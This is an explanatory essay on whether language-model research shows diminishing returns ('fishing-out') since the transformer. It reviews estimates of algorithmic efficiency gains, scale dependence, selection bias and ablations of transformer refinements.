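# Evidence of fishing-out in transformer language-model research

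## What fishing-out means and how progress in language models is measured

Fishing-out is the tendency for further improvements in a field to require more research effort as researchers use up the easier ideas. The term compares a field to a pond where the first anglers take the fish that are easiest to catch. Economists have studied the returns to research in computer hardware, crop yields and medicine, among other fields. Language models, a more recent case, are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they underlie today's chatbots and coding agents. Nearly all of the strong ones are based on the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017.

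Recent language models still clearly resemble earlier transformers. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI writes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4 models retain the transformer architecture, then lists the parts it changed. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compared GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, found them structurally similar, and asked whether the field had merely been refining the same basic design. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, departs further from that design. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 93 layers in its published configuration, of which 24 give the model access to the whole earlier text, as a transformer layer does. The other 69 use a variant that needs fewer computing resources and keeps only a running summary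 of fixed size.

Capability has meanwhile risen fast. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that, on an index that puts models of different dates on a common scale, the top score among publicly available models rose from 323 in early June 2026 to 368 in early December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so any gains over K3 came from further training. In July, Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 still placed it behind Claude Fable 5.

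One of two competing readings of this history is that architectural innovation slowed after 2017, and that the gains now come from data, scale and post-training. Byrnes (2026), who admits to having no experience of training such models, guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the gain from the transformer itself with well-chosen settings. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of older and newer designs and datasets, and attributed the larger share of the efficiency gain to the data.

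On the other reading, efficiency kept improving through many refinements, most of them modest. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that frontier companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports no clear drop in the rate of algorithmic progress after the transformer appeared. Moonshot reports that K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but the figure covers architecture, training and data recipes together, so it fits either reading.

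Some of the evidence is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides changes in benchmark scores into contributions from scale, progress shared by all developers, and know-how specific to individual firms. At the frontier, scale alone accounts for more than the entire observed increase. But the paper also compares two models with nearly equal scores, the second trained with about one-fiftieth of the compute, and attributes roughly equal parts of the saving to shared progress and firm-specific know-how.

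### What a transformer does

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), which presents a teaching library, describes GPT-2 as embeddings for tokens and positions, a repeated stack of attention and feed-forward blocks, and an output head.

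Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the corresponding values. In "The bridge closed because its cables had rusted", the vector for "its" can take up information from "bridge". The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

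The feed-forward layer then handles each token separately, passing its vector through a small neural network. The model adds each layer's output to its input (a residual connection), which preserves information across dozens of blocks. Normalization rescales the vectors to keep their values in a steady range; without it, deep stacks train badly. Position information is necessary because a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms. GPT-2 supplies it by adding a learned vector for each position.

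Later models keep this plan but swap the parts. Meta's Llama family, as Raschka describes it, uses a simpler normalization, adds position information in the attention step, uses a gated network in the feed-forward layer and, from Llama 3, shares keys and values within groups of queries to save memory. Kimi K3 has no explicit position information. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) judges most of the model's new components to be old ones modified for efficiency. The exception is a change to the residual connections, which improves the loss slightly and raises the cost of training by about 4%.

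### Training, loss and compute

The output head, at the top of the stack, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats these predictions over a huge text collection and adjusts the parameters after each batch. The loss is the average error, where the error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69; at one quarter, the loss is 1.39.

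Post-training further trains a model after pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for success. For its V4 series, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using examples and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned.

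Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training or running a model takes. For pretraining, researchers use the approximation

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter and token to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. Conventions differ in detail; Patel and Han, for example, leave the embedding parameters out of N. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, N counts the active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

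### Compute-equivalent gain

A fall in loss from 2.10 to 2.05 is hard to interpret, and five points on one benchmark may be worth more than five on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore translated improvements into a common currency. They take a model trained with compute C, note its performance with the improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. With invented numbers:

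- Old method: 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5.
- New method: 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

The gain from an improvement may depend on the amount of compute at which one measures it. Suppose we plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, after subtracting the lowest loss any model could reach. Each method then gives a roughly straight line sloping downward. An improvement moves the line to the left, and the horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the gain. The gain is constant if the lines are parallel, but if the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute and is therefore scale-dependent.

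Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C) for this reason: the new method matches the old one at compute C while using only C/f(C). If the old method's loss above the floor is a·C^(−α) and the new method's is b·C^(−α′), then

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every C. If α = 0.08 and α′ = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2. An innovation that gives a 2× gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then give 5× at 10²⁰ and about 32× at 10²⁴, even if nobody improved it.

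Such growth can be mistaken for a stream of new ideas. Byrnes imagines a field that switches from LSTMs, an earlier kind of recurrent network, to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, an analyst who ignores scale dependence will report a further tenfold algorithmic improvement between those years.

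Measured progress therefore depends heavily on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in their growing compute budgets. The extrapolated gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2×.

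This measure misses some kinds of progress entirely. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention faster on graphics chips without changing the number of operations. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by removing instabilities and memory limits that kept researchers from using large amounts of compute. Comparisons between small models barely reflect that contribution.

Gains from post-training are hard to summarize because they are often specific to a task. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, at more than 3,900 for following instructions but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. Gains from better data are also hard to measure, because loss on one text collection is not comparable with loss on another. Patel and Han therefore had to score their models on benchmarks, which are noisier than loss.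 These are good reasons to treat any single figure for the efficiency of language models as partial.

### Effort and returns

Efficiency is the output of research. Fishing-out concerns the relation between that output and the effort behind it, which economists describe with an idea production equation. In its simplest form:

Ȧ/A = R · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software efficiency, Ȧ/A its proportional growth rate and R the research effort at a given moment. The exponent β measures how much harder proportional progress gets as efficiency rises, and any positive value means fishing-out. If β is zero, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement.

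Solving the equation shows that reaching efficiency A from a very low starting level takes a cumulative effort of A^β/β. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before. Equivalently, efficiency grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/β, so each doubling of cumulative effort produces 1/β doublings of efficiency, and 1/β is the returns parameter, r.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the fuller version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which effort has its own exponent, λ, and r equals λ/β. If λ is below one, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice the progress, which is known as the "stepping on toes" effect. The simple form sets λ to one.

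The value r = 1 matters in models of AI takeoff, which describe how fast AI might improve once AI systems do the research themselves. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the argument. Suppose all research is automated and the stock of chips stays fixed. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, R = cA, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Substituting gives Ȧ/A = c·A^(1−β). If β is below one, each improvement speeds up the next, and efficiency in the model goes to infinity in finite time. If β is above one, each improvement still helps, but too little to offset the rising difficulty, so growth slows.

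| β | r | Effort for the next doubling, relative to the last | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last, if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4× | 0.7× |
| 1 | 1 | 2× | 1× |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4× | 2× |

Fishing-out is present in every row, so finding it in language-model research would not rule out a takeoff. Whether a takeoff is possible depends on how strong the fishing-out is. Some published estimates of r for software are above one and others are below.

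The threshold does not account for the possibility that progress depends on experiments whose compute requirements do not fall as software improves. Strictly, it applies to the efficiency of running AI researchers, whereas most measurements for language models are of training efficiency.

### What would count as evidence

The rate of invention does not by itself show whether fishing-out is occurring, because it also depends on how many researchers are working. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Progress has been steady for decades, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al.) found that doubling density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Conversely, if a laboratory moves half its architecture team to reinforcement learning, new architectures will appear more slowly even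 though they are no harder to find.

Arguments about language models often conflate observations that need different evidence. Fewer new architectures may mean that the good ones have already been found or, equally, that the existing one works well and researchers see better prospects elsewhere. Counting designs cannot show which explanation is right.

Smaller gains per idea are also ambiguous evidence of fishing-out, since small ideas may take little research effort. Suppose one large idea makes training 2.6 times as efficient and takes 100 researcher-years. Ten small ideas that each make training 1.1 times as efficient give the same total gain if they combine fully, and at five researcher-years each they take 50 researcher-years. The typical idea would be smaller, but the same progress would take half the effort.

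Fishing-out means that each unit of gain takes more research effort than before. Gains have to be measured proportionally, for example in doublings of efficiency, because β describes proportional progress. They also have to come from research. When a gain is scale-dependent, a larger training budget raises measured efficiency without a new idea, and dividing that rise by the number of researchers attributes to them a gain that came from the budget. Epoch AI argues in an essay on software progress that existing takeoff models overlook this and so overstate the returns to research.

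Effort is harder to measure. Erdil and colleagues list ways a measure of effort can go wrong, and several apply here. A count of researchers leaves out the growing amount of compute they use for experiments. A narrow count, such as people at the leading laboratories, can grow much faster than a count of everyone in machine learning because it starts from a lower base.

The difference directly affects r, which one can estimate roughly by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. If efficiency doubles three times while the narrow count of effort doubles six times and the broad count three times, r is 0.5 using the narrow count and 1 using the broad one. Choosing between such measures by their fit to the data often fails too. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases no measure of effort explains the record significantly better than assuming that effort has no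 effect.

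## How much of the measured progress came from the transformer itself

To test for fishing-out after 2017, we need to know how much efficiency grew once the transformer existed. Most published rates combine that growth with the gain from the transformer. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which infers the pace of progress from models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained old and new designs and compared them directly. In the current version of their paper, the transformer accounts for most of the gain, and all later changes together account for a factor of about ten by 2023.

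### The historical estimate

The 2024 study covers 231 language models with known size, training data and date, and with scores on at least one of three standard text collections. It starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which predicts a model's loss from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^n + B/D^d

E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. The researchers then added time to the equation by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more every year, as if N and D had each grown by a fixed percentage. They estimated those percentages by fitting the equation to the 231 models.

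The researchers compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Only the combined rate of progress was statistically significant, so the researchers could not tell whether it came from better use of parameters or better use of tokens.

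Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this algorithmic progress improved performance as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so scale contributed more. The study also estimated how much of the improvement came from each by averaging the effect of each factor over different combinations of the others. By this method, 60–95% of the gains came from scaling and 5–40% from algorithms.

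To isolate the transformer's contribution, the researchers gave transformers their own constant reduction in loss. They estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. This equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, so by this estimate most of the algorithmic gains came from something other than the transformer.

Algorithms' share of the measured improvement fell over time. They explain about a third of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 transformer, but only about 7% of the improvement from that transformer to GPT-3. The decline may reflect fishing-out. In an account of the study by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the lead researchers, instead attributes it to compute growing much faster while algorithmic progress continued at a roughly constant rate.

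To test whether the rate of progress had changed, the study allowed one rate before a given year and another after it. The estimated later rate was faster for every cut-off year from 2016 to 2020, clearly for 2017 but only slightly for the others. The researchers describe their approach as statistically under-powered, so it could easily have missed a moderate slowdown. Even a constant rate would not be evidence against fishing-out, because the study did not measure research effort.

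### Whitfill's objection

The fitted equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in any given year. That is implausible, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes a large part of the differences in efficiency to individual firms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that such differences can distort the estimated rate of progress, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods perform in smaller tests. The differences would only add noise if they were unrelated to the size of training runs.

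Differences in laboratories' methods that an analyst cannot observe can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose the laboratory with the best methods uses only a modest dataset because that is enough to beat its rivals, while a rival with weaker methods trains on far more data and reaches a similar loss. The analyst will conclude that extra data is worth little. Because datasets also grew over the years, the analyst will then attribute too much of the fall in loss to the passage of time and overestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best methods instead tend to use the most data, the estimate will be too low. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible.

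The data term of the equation, B/D^d, shows most clearly how large the error could be. The estimated rate of progress in using data is the rate at which this term shrank each year, divided by the exponent d. The 2024 study estimates the rate of shrinkage at 0.036 and d at 0.040, a ratio of 0.9, which makes a token worth about 2.5 times as much each year. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed cannot have this bias, and they put d at about 0.37. With that value, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the yearly factor to 1.1. Whitfill therefore estimates, as a first pass, that the study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Applied to the whole estimate, this correction would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

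A correction this large is probably too much. Whitfill warns that the two values of d could differ for many reasons. One reason, given in the 2024 study, is that most of its models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike. The algebra in Whitfill's note also limits how much selection can explain. In its simplified model, a bias strong enough to lower d from 0.37 to 0.04 would also inflate the yearly figure of 0.036. True progress would then be negative unless datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster.

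Smaller biases could still change the estimate a lot. Whitfill simulated the problem using the study's real dataset sizes and dates, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when dataset size and unobserved quality had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. These figures depend on how much quality is assumed to vary between laboratories, which nobody has measured well.

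Anson Ho, the other lead researcher, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. The essay keeps the study's central estimate, rounded to 3× a year, but gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× based on updated data.

The study's preferred equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later estimate based on benchmark scores, keeps that assumption in its main analysis, but its appendix explains how the gain might grow with the training budget. The 2024 study also tried equations whose exponents change over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred equation did, so the historical record is a poor guide to whether gains depend on scale.

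### Training the old and new designs

Whitfill recommends experiments as one way around selection bias, because an experimenter can vary the algorithm and the compute separately. Gundlach and colleagues did so with three designs:

- **LSTM:** a recurrent network with one layer, which reads tokens in order and carries a running summary forward. Its settings mostly follow strong practice from 2017.
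- **Historical transformer:** a transformer with older choices for normalization, position information, the feed-forward layer and the learning-rate schedule.
- **Modern transformer:** the same model with the current standard choices.

The models were very small. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, with 40 training tokens per parameter. By the formula C = 6ND, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design, because a setting that suits a transformer may work poorly for an LSTM. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

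For each design, the researchers selected the runs with the lowest loss for their compute, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward. The loss above the floor was:

- LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Historical transformer: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)
- Modern transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

With ten times as much compute, the LSTM's loss above the floor falls by 14% and the modern transformer's by 19%. The historical transformer's already falls by more than 18%, so most of the change in slope came with the transformer itself.

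The LSTM therefore falls further behind as compute budgets grow. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77×, close to some earlier estimates but above the 2024 study's interval.

The paper then extends the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 budget on a trend line for notable models, which is lower than the trend for the best-performing models alone. At that budget, the fit for the historical transformer predicts a loss of about 0.81 above the floor. Solving the LSTM equation for the same loss gives about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1,400 times as much. The published decomposition implies a similar ratio, about 1,300×. The gap would thus have grown more than fifteenfold between 2017 and 2023 because training runs became larger, without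 any improvement to the transformer's design.

### What is left after the transformer

The paper divides the full extrapolated gain over the LSTM by 2023, which is 3,360×, into three parts. One part depends on how developers split compute between parameters and data. The paper assumes that they first followed the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) and then switched to the Chinchilla rule, which corrected it.

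| Step | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total, in logarithms | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% | Extrapolation from the small models |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% | Calculation from a published formula |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% | Small-scale experiments and an estimate from the literature |

The 352× applies to a transformer that splits its compute badly. Correcting the split brings the transformer's advantage to the 1,300× above.

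The first version of the paper gave a much larger total, over 20,000×. That figure still appears in 2026 commentary, including Epoch AI's essay and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August. Part of the difference arises because the larger total applied to 2025 training budgets. For 2023, the first version gave 6,930×, about twice the current figure.

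Everything after the transformer produced a combined gain of about 9.6× (3.7 × 2.6), or 1.46× a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. The factor of 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla correction, which fixed a mistake about how to use an existing design. Without it, the gain is 2.6×, or 1.17× a year.

Even this lower rate depends a good deal on an assumption. The researchers measured a combined gain of only 1.33× from the changes that separate the modern transformer from the historical one. The rest of the 2.6× comes from mixture-of-experts models, which they did not test. For these they took a gain of 2× from the literature, a value that other work disputes. The measured 1.33× alone amounts to about 5% a year.

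The 1.33× estimate may also be too low. The paper treats this gain as the same at every scale, although the fitted exponents differ slightly (0.089 and 0.093). If that difference is real and persists at larger scales, the gain would be between 2× and 3× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the overall rate after the transformer would be about 1.6× a year instead of 1.46×. But the difference is only 0.004 and was measured on very small models, so it may not be real.

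These rates are much lower than the 2.7× a year in the 2024 study, but they don't measure the same things. At 2.7× a year, efficiency would have grown about 380-fold between 2017 and 2023. Dividing by the study's 7.2× for the transformer leaves about 53×, which includes gains from better data that the 9.6× omits. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of up to 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, but consider them too uncertain to add to the total. Multiplying the 9.6× by both would give 48×, close to the 53× from the older study. The match may be partly luck, since the researchers also found that combined improvements yield less than the product of their separate gains. But it suggests that the two studies differ more on how much the transformer contributed than on the years after 2017.

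We can't tell from the decomposition whether 1.17× or 1.46× a year is a slowdown, because it provides no earlier rate for comparison. Its baseline is a standard LSTM of a kind that existed by 2012, and the researchers cite evidence that later variants brought little benefit. If so, architecture may also have improved little in the five years before the transformer. That would fit a field where large improvements are rare and unpredictable, as well as one where the easy ideas have run out.

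### Progress compared with what

The growth rate also depends on the reference algorithm. In the paper's series of mixture-of-experts transformers, growth relative to an LSTM is 63% a year, all of it from training budgets, which grow about 4.1-fold a year on the trend line. There is no growth relative to a dense transformer, and the growth rate relative to a transformer under the Kaplan rule varies with scale.

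Comparing today's models with LSTMs is a reasonable way to estimate how much compute today's performance would have required without the transformer. The comparison is misleading as a test for fishing-out after 2017, because it counts the effect of larger compute budgets as new progress. The dense transformer is a much better baseline for that test, though it leaves only a few improvements to measure, and the result depends heavily on the figure for mixture-of-experts.

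Another approach is to hold compute fixed, which Forethought does using the paper's earlier figures. With the compute budgets actually used, efficiency grew 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it grew 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to the transformer, so progress since then would be much slower.

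Work that uses these estimates has been slow to adopt the distinction. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. They list the assumption that progress does not depend on scale as a weakness in the available data.

Scale dependence is unlikely to explain all of the fast progress that other studies report. Epoch AI's essay points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so larger budgets cannot have produced those gains. The essay considers better data a more likely cause.

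### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest training runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the decomposition applies to a budget about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the slopes has a large effect. The researchers tested this by changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. If the lines still pass through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If only the exponent changes, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×, but that also alters the losses within the range of the experiments, so the narrower range is more informative.

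Nearly all of this uncertainty is about the gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer. The 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction comes from a formula, and the 2.6× comes from separate experiments and the literature, so neither depends on the LSTM's slope. Dividing the narrower range by their product, 9.6, leaves about 50× to 3,700× for the switch. The estimate of later progress has its own problems, but it doesn't depend on the long extrapolation from the LSTM.

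The fits are tight, with a margin of at most 0.001 on each exponent. A greater risk is that the LSTM could have done better with different settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a more extensive search might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, an older optimizer long seemed much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

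The researchers checked some of their choices. A two-layer LSTM performed worse than a one-layer LSTM at every size. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other choices may have held the LSTM back. For instance, training adjusted its parameters only for connections spanning up to 32 tokens, although its sequences were 128 tokens long.

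The baseline also excludes later recurrent networks. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports competitive performance from a modernized LSTM whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. If recurrent networks can come close to transformers, the large gap in the experiments reflects weaknesses of 2017 LSTMs as well as the strengths of attention. The gap would still fairly measure what the field gained by switching when it did.

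The short sequences probably bias the result the other way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that LSTMs predict tokens near the start of a text as well as transformers do, but fall behind on later ones. A test on 128 tokens shows little of this advantage, and the models of 2023 worked with far longer texts. The 2024 study did not control for text length either, and notes that longer texts might have raised its estimate for the transformer.

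The decomposition's omissions may matter more for the question of fishing-out than any of these choices. The researchers ran no experiments on datasets, left out post-training, and stopped at 2023, when developers had not yet begun training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to using about ten times as much compute. That is slightly more than the 9.6× the decomposition assigns to all work on model design and scaling in the six years after the transformer.

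## Gains from refining the transformer block

Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 1.33× from the four changes that separate their modern transformer from their historical one. When they measured the same changes one at a time, the product of the gains was 3.55×. The lower figure may understate the value of years of work on the block, depending on how the gains overlap, how they change with scale, and whether loss captures the benefits the changes were meant to provide.

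### The standard refinements

The original feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix, applies a simple function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁)W₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 used GELU, a smoother curve of similar shape. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), the Google researcher Noam Shazeer tried several layers with a gate, including SwiGLU:

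SwiGLU(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer computes two sets of features and uses one to scale the other. The third matrix adds parameters, so designers usually make the layer narrower to compensate. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.17× over GELU in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, after allowing for the extra parameters. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

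Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) quotes the remark and describes the theoretical reasons for the improvement as still poorly understood. Researchers who find improvements by trial and error have little basis for estimating how many are left.

Rotary embeddings changed how the model represents position. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector, and GPT-2 added a learned vector. Rotary embeddings instead act inside attention. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the contribution of one pair to the attention score is

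(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

where R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ. Position therefore enters the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain over the sine and cosine pattern at 1.44×. They cite a 2021 post from the research group EleutherAI that found 10–30%, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025), which estimated 70%. Some of the spread may come from text length, since the 1.44× comes from sequences of only 128 tokens. Sanderson and colleagues also proposed that the value of large transitions, such as the one from LSTMs to transformers, might depend on compute, and Gundlach and colleagues then tested this idea.

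Normalization changed in two ways. The original transformer normalized after each attention or feed-forward layer F, and later models normalize before it:

- After: x becomes LayerNorm(x + F(x))
- Before: x becomes x + F(RMSNorm(x))

With normalization before each layer, x itself passes through the whole stack without rescaling, which makes deep models easier to train. RMSNorm is also a simpler operation. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, whereas RMSNorm skips the subtraction:

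RMSNorm(x) = g ⊗ x / √(mean of the squared entries)

where g is a learned scale. Moving the normalization gave 1.87×, the largest gain from any refinement of the block in these ablations. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm gave only 1.09×. GPT-2 already normalized before each layer in 2019, so the most valuable of these changes was also one of the earliest.

QK-norm applies the same operation to queries and keys before the model compares them:

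score = RMSNorm(q) · RMSNorm(k) / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. Leaving aside the learned scales, a normalized vector has length √d, so the score cannot exceed √d, or 8 when d is 64. Ordinary attention has no such limit. Very large scores put nearly all the weight on one token and can destabilize training. Gundlach and colleagues did not test QK-norm, but a later study of larger models did.

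### Why single gains do not multiply

The same ablations show a larger shortfall when the comparison starts from an LSTM. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer was 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM, but multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicts 21.7×.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this by analogy with a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. An ablation likewise removes one part from a design that researchers developed with that part in place, so it may measure the harm from the mismatch as well as the value of the part. Two refinements may also solve the same problem, in which case adding the second to the first helps little.

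Kimi K3, for example, has no explicit position information. Its layers that carry a running summary process the text in order, which probably supplies what rotary embeddings would have added. A change that yields a 1.44× improvement in one design can therefore yield none in another.

The size of the overlap is uncertain because the figures come from two methods. The combined gain of 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many runs, but the gain from each change alone comes from individual training runs. A footnote in the paper gives the combined gain from individual runs as 2.7×, which is more directly comparable with the predicted 3.55× and leaves a much smaller overlap. In logarithms, the four changes together achieve 78% of the predicted gain by this method and only 23% by curve fitting.

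When improvements overlap, multiplying their published gains overstates research output, and so understates how much effort each unit of progress took. For example, multiplying the gains from ten papers that each report a 1.2× improvement gives 6.2×, but the field might actually gain only 3×.

### Extending the fitted curves

Because the fitted exponents differ slightly, the combined gain would grow with scale. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the historical curve, 74.9 · C^(−0.089), gives a loss of 2.30 above the floor. The modern curve, 86.2 · C^(−0.093), reaches the same loss at 8.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 1.2×. At 10²² FLOP, the historical curve gives 0.825, which the modern transformer would reach with 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, a gain of nearly 2×.

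This calculation is fragile. The published exponents have only three decimal places, so the true value for the historical transformer could be anywhere from 0.0885 to 0.0895. Keeping the other numbers fixed gives:

| Exponent of the historical transformer | Gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0885 | 1.5× | 2.6× |
| 0.0890 | 1.2× | 1.95× |
| 0.0895 | 0.96× | 1.5× |

Rounding alone could turn a modest gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP into a slight disadvantage, and rounding the modern transformer's exponent could have the same effect. At a loss of 5.3, the researchers report a gain of 1.33×, but the rounded curves give about 1.0×. That loss also corresponds to about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is below the range they used to fit the curves. Extrapolating to five orders of magnitude more compute adds the usual risk that the curves bend.

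### How many published changes transfer

The refinements above are the ones that lasted. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes in one codebase, using models of about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains disappeared or fell within the variation between repeated runs. By a later count, about five of the changes gave a meaningful improvement.

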